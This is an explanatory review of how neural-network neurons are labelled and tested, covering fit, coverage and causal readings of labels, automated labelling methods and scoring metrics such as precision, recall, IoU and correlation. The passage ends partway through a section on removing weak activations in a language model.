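# What neuron explanations leave out: missing concepts and missing causal links from input to decision

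## What a neuron explanation claims

A neuron explanation is a short description of what one unit in a neural network responds to. For example, a researcher might label a unit "dog faces" in a network that sorts photographs. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote "years, specifically four-digit years" for a unit in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. These descriptions are appealing because a network's internal rules come from training, not from a programmer. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are right, and people can learn almost nothing from reading those numbers. If every unit had a plain-language label, an auditor might be able to check a model for bias or danger by reading the labels. How realistic this is depends on what a label is taken to mean, and the same label can be read as three quite different claims.

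### Neurons, layers and representations

A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function (a common choice turns negative totals into zero). The result is the neuron's activation. Researchers say that a neuron fires when its activation is above zero. A layer's activations on an input form a vector, which is the layer's representation of that input.

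Many layers in image classifiers are convolutional, meaning that they apply one small set of weights across the whole picture and produce an activation at every position. Researchers usually count the resulting map, or channel, as one neuron, and take its peak when they need a single number. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau and colleagues (2020) examined VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers that had been trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, without any object labels. One of its neurons, unit 150, worked as an aeroplane detector. Checking only whether its peak activation exceeded 23.4 identified the aeroplane classes in ImageNet, a separate photograph collection, with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

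Most language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds something to that vector. The layer's attention mechanism moves information between tokens, while its MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time and contains the neurons that people label. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as a unit in the intermediate layer of an MLP whose output is a single number, computed after the nonlinearity.

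What happens to that number next is simple. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. If $x$ is the residual stream at a token, $a_i(x)$ the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ its vector, the MLP as a whole performs

$$x \;\leftarrow\; x + \sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i .$$

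The activation $a_i$ changes with the input, while $w_i$ is fixed after training. This raises two questions about a transformer neuron: which inputs make $a_i$ large, and what does adding $w_i$ do to the layers above? The usual kind of label covers only the first question. In many recent models, the activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which has first gone through the nonlinearity. This product can be negative, in which case the neuron moves the residual stream in the direction $-w_i$. Some researchers therefore describe each sign of a neuron, which they call a pole, separately.

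A concept is a property of inputs that people can name and recognise, such as "striped" or "plural subject". A label is the word, phrase or formula given as the explanation of one neuron. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) includes the example "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. The best-known example, a neuron in an image network, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, as overlapping directions in the representation.

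People often use "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, argues that polysemanticity is an observation, while superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. A network could represent fewer concepts than it has neurons and still store each concept along a direction that mixes several neurons. Every neuron would then look polysemantic even though the network has no superposition.

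### Three claims behind one label

Take a neuron in a language model that somebody has labelled "years". The most modest reading is that the neuron fires when the text refers to a year and stays quiet when it does not. This is a claim of fit. A demanding version of it also predicts how strongly the neuron fires. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, turned the modest version into something one can test. They treat a label $E$ as standing for a set of strings, written $[\![E]\!]$, and read the label as the claim that for every string $q$ in a test set,

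$$a(q) > 0 \quad\text{if and only if}\quad q \in [\![E]\!].$$

Someone has to decide which inputs belong in the set an explanation describes. The set for "years between 2000 and 2003" contains "2001" and "the year before 2002", and Huang and colleagues had to specify that "between" includes both end points. Some labels are too vague to define a set. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which leaves unclear whether 1995 should make it fire.

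A label can be wrong because the neuron does not fire on something the label describes, or because it fires on something else. Huang and colleagues print examples of both errors for a GPT-2 XL neuron labeled "years, specifically four-digit years". The neuron fired on 1959 but not on 2003, and it also fired in a sentence about revamping a website.

A reader with a full list of labels for a layer may take it as an inventory of everything the layer encodes. That is a claim about coverage of the whole representation, so no single label can make it true. Finally, a reader may take a label as a causal explanation. For example, when the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024", the reader may see that a neuron labeled "years" is active and conclude that it explains the answer.

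Labels can perfectly match when each neuron in a layer fires and still miss a concept that the layer encodes. For example, a layer could have two neurons that both fire on all references to years and on nothing else. Past years give them activations of 3 and 1, and future years give them 1 and 3. By the test of Huang and colleagues, "years" is a perfect label for each neuron. But the first activation minus the second is positive for past years and negative for future years, and a neuron in the next layer could compute that difference with two weights. The layer therefore encodes tense, which neither label mentions. A stricter score that also checked the strength of firing would show that "years" leaves some variation unexplained, but not that the missing concept is tense.

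Even if the inventory included the difference between the two neurons, and so named everything the layer encodes, the causal reading could still be false, because a network may encode a concept in a place it doesn't use for the task at hand. Huang and colleagues tested for this with an interchange intervention, running the model on "The year after 2023 is" while giving the neuron the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses the year from this neuron to produce its answer, the output should become 2001. If the model still answers 2024, the neuron encodes years but doesn't supply the one used in the answer. They found no task on which intervening on a single neuron of GPT-2 XL changed the model's behaviour in the way the neuron's label predicted.

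If the neuron fires equally strongly on 2000 and 2023, the swap leaves its activation unchanged, so the neuron fails the test however well "years" describes it. The neuron may still affect the output, since silencing it might lead the model to complete the sentence with an ordinary noun instead of a date. A causal claim therefore needs to specify a contrast. Different neurons can explain why the model predicts a year rather than a noun and why it predicts 2024 rather than 2001, and the label "years" doesn't specify which of these the neuron is supposed to explain.

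### The two links in a causal claim

The survey by Lee and colleagues sorts methods for explaining concepts in neural networks into groups that match these claims fairly well. They first separate explanations of single neurons from explanations of whole layers. Work on whole layers, which bears on coverage, typically trains a small classifier, or probe, to read a concept from the full representation. They warn that a probe may pick up a correlation that the network does not use. For single neurons, one family of methods tests fit by comparing activations with the presence of a concept. The other family is causal. An experimenter can either change the input and watch the neuron or change the neuron and watch the output, a distinction that is easy to overlook when reading a label.

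The claim that an input concept causes a neuron to fire is stronger than the claim that the concept fits the neuron's activations, because a concept can fit on ordinary text without being the cause. A neuron that detects four-digit numerals will look like a "years" neuron on news articles, where most four-digit numerals are years. If the neuron still fires when "born in 1959" is changed to "1959 bottles", which keeps the digits but removes the year, the digits were the cause. Among the studies in the survey, Kádár and colleagues (2017) removed single words from short word sequences and recorded how much a neuron's activation changed. Na and colleagues (2018) collected the sentences that activated a neuron most, broke them into phrases, and repeated each phrase until it filled a synthetic sentence of fixed length. The neuron's average activation on that sentence measured what the phrase contributed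 without its usual context.

None of this concerns the model's output. To test the link from neuron to output, Dai and colleagues (2022) gave the language model BERT statements of fact with a word hidden, such as "Rome is the capital of ___". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to filling the blank, then suppressed or doubled the activation of the neurons that seemed to contribute most and measured the change in accuracy.

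Some of the clearest evidence on this link comes from ablation in image networks, which means replacing a neuron's activation with zero or with its average. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reported that removing one neuron hardly affects a classifier's overall accuracy but significantly damages its accuracy on a subset of the classes, so overall accuracy can hide a neuron's importance. When Bau and colleagues removed the neurons most important to a class together, accuracy on that class fell to near chance. Such results show that the neurons matter to the class, but not which property of the photograph they pass on. A label chosen only for its fit to the activation doesn't settle this either, because the class may depend on a part of the activation that the label doesn't describe.

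In a transformer, the description of when a neuron activates can also differ from the words the neuron promotes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" to the prediction, both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates does not contain "John".

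A concept may change a neuron's activation, and the neuron may affect the output, without the concept affecting the output through that neuron. For example, changing a singular subject to a plural one might raise a neuron's activation from 0.2 to 0.6, while in other sentences, where its activation is 5, silencing it changes the verb form. If later layers respond only to activations above 2, the change to a plural subject doesn't affect the verb through this neuron. Finlayson and colleagues (2021), whose work Lee and colleagues place among studies of the link between neuron and output, used a method that avoids this problem. They left the sentence in the singular, set one neuron to the activation it would have had with a plural subject, and measured how far the model's preference between verb forms shifted. A unit that transmits a change in this way is called a mediator. Evidence of mediation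 supports the claim that a concept influenced an output through a particular neuron, which is what people usually want to know when they ask why a network made a decision.

### The dispute over single neurons

Many researchers have changed their minds about whether single neurons are worth labelling, and some have recently changed back. In 2023, a project at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. According to figures that Chan cites, only 5,203 of the labels captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activations. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the best-scoring labels and found that the neurons fired on 64% of the strings their labels covered, while the labels covered 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) proposed replacing neurons with learned features. It used a sparse autoencoder,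 a second network that rewrites a representation as a few active features from a large dictionary, and many researchers adopted this approach.

In 2026 several groups returned to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026), who had started the OpenAI project, estimated from preliminary audits of one open model that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. The studies by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap followed in November. If Cammarata's figure holds up, it is encouraging for fit, because a short label can describe a neuron with one main job. It is less encouraging for coverage, because the two imaginary "years" neurons would each count as having one main job even though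 their labels would still omit the distinction between past and future.

Other researchers remain unconvinced. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still assume that neurons are polysemantic. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes an intermediate position, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to predict almost as well as before. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, about 286,000 per token in the largest Gemma 3 model against 14,000 in the smallest. Even if every neuron's label fits, that is a great many labels to read for one token.

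## Writing a label and checking that it fits

Writing hundreds of thousands of labels by hand is impractical, so researchers have automated the work. The automatic procedures all run the network on a collection of inputs, called the probing dataset, record when a neuron fires, and search a set of candidate labels for the one that best matches the record. They differ in which candidates they search and how much of the record they use, and these choices determine what the labels cannot describe.

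### Matching neurons to outlined objects

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared neurons with pictures in which people had already marked what was where. They merged five annotated collections into one called Broden. It has outlines for objects, parts and materials; whole-picture labels for scenes and textures; and one of eleven colour names for every pixel. Their procedure labels a neuron in four steps.

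1. Run the network on every Broden picture and find the threshold that the neuron's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Stretch each activation map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the neuron's mask.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the mask and the concept's outline, over all pictures with annotations of that type. Divide by the number of pixels that lie in at least one of the two. The result is the intersection over union, or IoU.
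4. Take the concept with the highest IoU as the label, provided that its IoU exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a neuron's mask covers 50 pixels, the outlines of lamps cover 50, and 20 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 80 pixels, so the IoU is 20/80, or 0.25, which is a strong match by the standards of this method. The cutoff is only 0.04. A mask and an outline of 52 pixels each reach it by sharing just 4 pixels (4/100), even though the mask misses more than nine-tenths of the lamp, so passing the cutoff is poor evidence that a particular label fits. Bau and colleagues used the cutoff to compare whole networks, and the networks' ranking hardly depended on its exact value.

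Because the mask always holds only about 0.5% of all pixels, a colour that covers more than an eighth of all pixels can't pass the cutoff, even if every pixel in the mask has that colour (0.005/0.125 = 0.04). In a collection with that much grey, the procedure could never label a neuron "grey".

Broden's list of concepts leaves a bigger gap. Bau and colleagues asked raters to judge labels for AlexNet, an early image classifier, using only neurons that people could describe consistently. The raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% of descriptions written by people. Broden has too few colours and textures to describe the first layer well, and Bau and colleagues warn that a neuron matching a concept absent from Broden will score low. A low score can therefore mean either that the neuron has no clear meaning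 or that its concept is missing from Broden.

One of their results gives some reason to label individual neurons. When they applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 neurons, which mixes the neurons but preserves all the information, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%.

### Formulas and phrases

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the masks and the IoU but allowed labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used a beam search, which scores the single concepts and keeps the ten best. It then repeatedly extends each with one more concept and keeps the ten best results, up to a set length. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the one-concept method labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula reached 0.17. It includes baseball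 fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excludes football fields, so "bullring" described only a small part of what the neuron detects.

Across the layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Some of that rise is expected, because a search that can still return a short formula shouldn't do worse when it can also try longer ones. At 0.099, about nine-tenths of the pixels in either region still lie outside the overlap. Mu and Andreas suggest noisy activations and concepts missing from Broden as possible reasons. The search may be another, since it keeps only the ten best partial formulas at each step and can drop one that would have led to the best full formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) proposes an exact search that is guaranteed to find the best formula.

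When they inspected 128 neurons by hand, Mu and Andreas judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% fired for at least some unrelated ones. The formulas alone would have given a different count, because a neuron can look polysemantic when the dataset has no annotation for what it detects. For example, the pictures showed that the neuron labeled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, which Broden doesn't annotate.

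A high score can also mislead. They labelled neurons in a second network, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. For unit 473, the search returned a formula that means roughly "the first sentence contains a noun, and the second does not contain 'sleeping', 'alone' or 'nobody'". Its IoU was 0.586, far above the scores of neurons whose rules they could recognise, but they classed the neuron as unclear. Nearly every sentence contains a noun, so the formula covers most inputs and will overlap well with any neuron that fires on most inputs.

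Both methods need outlined pictures, and *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate labels, notes that this confines compositional labels mainly to convolutional neurons. MILAN, which *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) presents, writes a phrase instead of choosing from a list. It takes the image regions $E$ that activate a neuron most and looks for the description $d$ that maximises

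$$\log P(d \mid E) - \log P(d).$$

A captioning model estimates the first probability and a language model estimates the second. The subtraction keeps generic phrases from scoring highest. If "an object" has probability 0.2 for these regions and 0.1 in general, its ratio is 2. If "dog noses" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.001, its ratio is 50, so the more specific phrase is chosen.

MILAN's labels are shorter than human ones (2.7 tokens on average against 4.5) and use about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600 in the human labels. MILAN's labels sometimes omit important words. It labeled one neuron "Food" where a person wrote "fruit, insects, food", and another "Grass" where a person wrote "green animals and plants".

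*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) uses no human annotations. It measures how well a word suits a picture with CLIP, a model that turns both pictures and texts into vectors. For $N$ pictures and $M$ candidate words, CLIP produces a table with $N$ rows and $M$ columns. The method averages the neuron's activation map on each picture, which gives $N$ numbers, and picks the word whose column is most similar to them. Lee and colleagues describe the candidates as the 20,000 most common English words. Averaging over the picture discards location, so a neuron for dog collars and a neuron for dogs may well get the same word. A property that CLIP does not recognise cannot become a label.

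### Labels that a language model writes and scores

The labels for GPT-2 come from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 first received texts with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description, which serves as the label. In the next step, called simulation, GPT-4 received the description and some texts without the activations, and predicted the activation on each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

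In a summary under the same title, OpenAI reports that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 had to propose possible counterexamples and revise its label after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Labels can now use any English words, but they are still limited by their vocabulary, as they were with Broden. A short phrase can't describe a neuron with many meanings, and OpenAI adds that some neurons may represent concepts people have no words for. It also warns that even a high-scoring label describes a correlation and could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

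### Vocabulary, dataset and activation range

Every label therefore depends on choices somebody made before looking at the neuron. The vocabulary is the most visible choice. The probing dataset is easier to forget, but changing it can change a label completely.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran the language model BERT on a large set of sentences, chose a neuron in its final layer and read the sentences that activated it most. These sentences seemed to share a clear pattern, but it was illusory, since sentences from another source could suggest a different pattern for the same neuron. The researchers attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to the fact that common text collections cover only a narrow part of possible English. Suppose a neuron responds to both dates and lists of ingredients. In a collection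 of history articles, its top twenty sentences will all contain dates, while in a collection of recipes, perhaps none will. Someone labeling the neuron from either collection would think the label was well supported, so the researchers recommend running the experiment on several datasets.

A label also depends on which part of the activation range is examined. Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5% of activations, and MILAN uses only the regions with the strongest response. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, argue that compositional labels have the same restriction. They instead divide the activation range into clusters and search for a formula in each. A larger dataset can make the problem worse. A labeller who always reads the top 20 examples sees the top 0.2% of 10,000 inputs, but only the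 top 0.002% of a million.

### Precision and recall

A label that came from a few strong examples needs testing on other inputs. Huang and colleagues, whose reading of a label as a set of strings the previous section introduced, measure two kinds of success. Let $Q$ be the test strings and $[\![E]\!]$ the strings that the label $E$ covers. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : q \in [\![E]\!],\ a(q) > 0\}|}{|\{q \in Q : q \in [\![E]\!]\}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\{q \in Q : q \in [\![E]\!],\ a(q) > 0\}|}{|\{q \in Q : a(q) > 0\}|}.$$

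A label's precision is the share of the strings it covers that make the neuron fire, and its recall is the share of the neuron's firings that it covers. A label that is too broad has low precision, and one that is too narrow has low recall. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

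Precision and recall need different test inputs. For precision, Huang and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that a label covers and put each into a sentence. For recall, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered them. They drew the 300 labels in their audit at random from about 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. The rates of 64% and 50% given earlier are the average precision and recall, and the F1 score, their harmonic mean, averaged 0.56. The researchers excluded ambiguous sentences, so if anything these figures overstate how well vague labels fit.

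These were labels that GPT-4's own scoring had put in the top 0.6%. To explain how such labels could do so badly, Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on "2000" and nothing else, with the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong. The simulation score used ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five at random. The five strong ones all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The error can show up only if a random text happens to contain "2001". If a fraction $p$ of all texts contain it, the probability of at least one among five is

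$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p.$$

If "2001" appears in one text out of 10,000, the chance that the test includes such a text is about 0.05%. In the other 99.95% of cases, the label can get a perfect score. A precision test draws its examples from the label, so about half of them contain "2001", and the neuron doesn't activate on any of those.

That test counts "2000" and "2001" equally, but it could instead weight them by how often they occur in ordinary text. If "2000" occurred nine times as often as "2001", the weighted precision would be 0.9. The weighted figure is better for predicting the neuron's activity on typical text, but an auditor should prefer the unweighted one because auditors usually worry about rare cases.

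### Which scores can detect a bad label

Researchers have scored labels in many other ways. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that the scores from 19 studies all compare the neuron's activation on each input with whether the concept is present in that input, or how likely it is to be. This let them test 18 scores on equal terms.

Their opening example has six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires only on the three pets.

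| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, the label "animal" can match "pet" on recall and "dog" can match it on precision, so checking a label requires both measures. In a very common kind of human study, raters see a neuron's top pictures and decide whether the label suits them. This measures only recall, so "animal" would pass.

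Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two sanity checks. In the first, they take a label that fits and remove the marks from a random half of the inputs marked as containing the concept, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the second, they mark random extra inputs until twice as many are marked, which imitates a label that is too broad. A usable score should fall in both checks on more than 90% of neurons. Only five of the 18 scores did: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which combines precision and recall across all activation thresholds.

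Most of the failures occur because concepts and firings are rare. Suppose a neuron fires on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and a label covers those 10 and 10 others. The label's accuracy is 99.9%, because on nearly all inputs the concept is absent and the neuron doesn't fire, but its precision and IoU are both 0.5. Correlation passed both checks when the inputs were a uniform random sample. On a mixture of top and random inputs, as in simulation scoring, it detected the extra labels for only 60% of neurons, which is the "2001" problem measured on real networks.

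Passing the checks is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested each metric on neurons whose meaning is known, such as the output neurons of a classifier. They measured how reliably it scored correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation reached 0.88, F1 and IoU 0.81, recall 0.67, and correlation computed on top and random inputs 0.66. Cosine similarity reached 0.87 but is sensitive to a neuron's average activation, so correlation seems the safer default.

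### What raters find when they see more than the top pictures

Measuring correlation with human judgement takes many ratings, most of them for pictures without the concept. Ratings can also be wrong, as about 13% were in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). At that error rate, if a concept appears in one picture out of 1,000, rating each picture once would yield about 130 false sightings and at most one true one.

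To solve this, they showed raters more of the pictures that probably mattered, those with a high activation in which SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, detected the concept. They then weighted each rating to correct for the uneven sampling. The mixture of top and random inputs also favours strong activations but doesn't correct for this. The method needed about a thirtieth of the ratings uniform sampling would have needed. To handle errors, they combined the ratings of each picture using Bayes' rule, in one version starting from SigLIP's estimate.

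The updated study, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. Three raters judged each of 180 pictures per label. The best method was a one-concept version of linear explanations, which fit a neuron's whole activation range. Its labels had an average correlation of 0.21 with neuron activation, followed by CLIP-Dissect at 0.15. Two methods that use large language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, reached 0.11 and 0.10. A label with a correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in its neuron's activation.

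I would trust the low level of these scores more than the order at the top.

The winning method used SigLIP to choose its labels, and SigLIP also supplied the starting estimate when the ratings were combined, so part of the method's lead may come from this overlap. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* shows that with a neutral starting point, the method's advantage over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant in either classifier. The language-model methods may have done poorly because they focus on the strongest activations, which produces labels too specific for the rest of the range. Their labels also varied more in quality from neuron to neuron. The study covers only late layers of classifiers trained on ImageNet. Broden lacks many of the animal species needed to label these neurons, so Network Dissection might do better on early layers or on scene classifiers.

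### How much a label depends on the sample

A label that wins on one sample of inputs might lose on another. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how large this risk is. With $|C|$ candidate labels and $n$ independent random inputs, the measured accuracy of every candidate lies, with probability at least $1-\delta$, within

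$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true accuracy. The label that wins on the sample is then at most $2r$ worse than the truly best candidate. For 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, $r$ is 0.023. Raising the number of candidates to 20,000 only increases it to 0.026, so a large vocabulary costs little in reliability.

Rare concepts require a much larger dataset because, for IoU, $n$ counts only the inputs on which the neuron fires or the concept appears. If only 100 of the 10,000 inputs count, $r$ grows to 0.23, which is more than the IoU of most labels in this field. The formula gives a worst case, and real errors will often be smaller, but a tester who reports the size of the full dataset can badly overstate the evidence for a rare concept.

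Yan and colleagues also test how stable the labels are. They draw 100 new datasets from the original one, with replacement, and run the labelling method on each. They then collect the most frequent labels until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs, which gives a set of possible labels instead of just one. On a ResNet-50 classifier, Network Dissection gave more stable sets, while CLIP-Dissect gave more varied and abstract labels, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Their guarantee that the set contains the right label assumes that this label was among those the method could choose from and scores higher than the others by a clear margin. Resampling also can't reveal the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found, because every new dataset contains only inputs from the old one. For example, a neuron in a chest X-ray model might respond to one hospital's markings and still get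 the label "lung opacity" in all 100 runs.

### Making new inputs from the label

One way to test a label on images outside the original dataset is to generate them. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) selects neurons whose strongest activations are far above their median, groups each neuron's top pictures into clusters, and uses CLIP to propose labels for each cluster. An image generator then makes pictures from each label, and the method measures how many of them activate the neuron above a level that only 1% of ordinary pictures reach. For one neuron, 98% of the pictures generated from "curly dense coat" passed that level, compared with 26% for "small round beards", although both labels came from the neuron's top pictures.

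On ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues' method had an average success rate of 86%, against 58% for CLIP-Dissect. The comparison is not quite fair, because they discard labels that score below the initial average and then recompute the average. Without this verification step, their method reached 73%, which still leaves out neurons that had no clear preference. The success rate is also a form of precision, so the label "black cat" would score very well for a neuron that fires on all cats. Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests using generated inputs are generally biased towards narrow labels, because a prompt records only some of the concepts in the picture. The test is also weaker where the generator produces poor images. For a network trained on satellite images, the success rate fell to 75%.

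### A procedure for testing a label

For a neuron that somebody has labelled "years", a careful tester could now proceed as follows.

1. Turn the label into a rule that decides whether any given input counts. Settle cases such as "the nineties" and "1959 bottles" before looking at activations.
2. Choose at least two datasets of different kinds, and keep both separate from the inputs that produced the label.
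3. Measure precision on inputs that the label covers, including unusual ones. With 20 inputs, a measured precision of 0.64 has a margin of error of about 0.21 either way. With 200 it is about 0.07.
4. Measure recall on inputs that make the neuron fire, weakly as well as strongly.
5. Compute the correlation on a uniform random sample, or on an uneven one with weights that correct for it. For image networks, *Beyond Top Activations* recommends automatic scoring below about 100 human ratings per neuron, a combination of the two up to about 1,000, and human ratings alone beyond that.
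6. Score some rivals in the same way: a broader label ("numbers"), a narrower one ("years after 1950") and a label taken from another neuron. Repeat the comparison on resampled data and keep every label that often wins.
7. Write or generate inputs that separate the concept from whatever usually accompanies it, such as four-digit numbers that aren't years and years spelled out in words.
8. Report the neurons and labels that failed along with those that passed, since a list of successes gives no idea how much of the layer remains without a usable label.

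## Checking weak activations and second meanings

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that, in the image classifier ResNet-50, the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly account for very little of its effect. Most labelling methods start from these inputs because they are assumed to account for most of it.

### How much of the effect comes from the top inputs

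They silenced the neurons one at a time, setting each one's activation to zero, and recorded what happened on every picture in ImageNet's validation set. Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the network classifies picture $x$ correctly and 0 otherwise. Let $L(x)$ be its loss, which is higher the less probability the network gives to the right answer. With $c_{\sim k}$ and $L_{\sim k}$ for the same quantities without neuron $k$, the neuron's impact on a picture is

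$$I_k(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c(x)-c_{\sim k}(x)}{\sum_{x'} c(x')} + \frac{L_{\sim k}(x)-L(x)}{\sum_{x'} L(x')}\right).$$

A positive impact means that the neuron helps. Oikarinen and Weng then ranked the $N$ pictures from the highest activation, $x_{(1)}$, to the lowest. Top Impact is the share of the neuron's total impact, ignoring signs, that falls on the first fraction $\beta$ of the ranking:

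$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i \le \beta N} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i \le N} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}.$$

If all pictures mattered equally, $TI_k(\beta)$ would equal $\beta$. The averages for ResNet-50 were as follows.

| Pictures included, strongest first | First layer | Last group of layers | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
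| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

MILAN uses the 15 pictures that activate a neuron most strongly (first row), and a common version of CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100 (second row). Those 100 pictures have more than seven times the average impact per picture, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total. For example, if 10 pictures out of 1,000 have an impact of 5 each and the other 990 have an impact of 1 each, the top 1% accounts for only 50/1,040 of the total, or about 4.8%.

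### A label for the whole range

To describe the rest, Oikarinen and Weng label a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts. The label predicts the activation on $x$ as

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x),$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the picture contains concept $c_i$, taken from annotations or from SigLIP. A regression over all candidate concepts, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, gives a rough ranking. A greedy search then tries the ten highest-ranked concepts, keeps whichever improves the predictions most, and repeats. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if the next one would add too little.

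The label for neuron 136 begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, so the predicted activation is 1.97 for a picture that certainly shows a sled and nothing else on the list. Snow and skiing activate this neuron most strongly. Dog-like animals also activate it, but more weakly, and the older methods miss this weaker response. Neuron 140 responds to birds at every activation level, but the kind of bird varies with the level.

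The weighted sums had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, twice the 0.19 of CLIP-Dissect. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones. The weighted sums scored 0.07 and the older methods about 0.02, on a scale where 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average and 1 is perfect.

A score of 0.07 is consistent with a correlation of 0.38. If a prediction has correlation $r$ with the activation, its typical error is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the error from always guessing the average. For $r = 0.38$ that factor is 0.93, so the disturbance to the network should shrink by about 7%. Halving the disturbance would take a correlation of about 0.87. Weighted sums can therefore reveal a second meaning, as they did for neuron 136, but leave most of the neuron's behaviour on a random picture unexplained.

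### Removing weak activations from a language model

Tigges and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, viewed strong activations much more favourably. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model. Each of its layers contains many small MLPs (experts), and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts (320 of 4,096 per layer) and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

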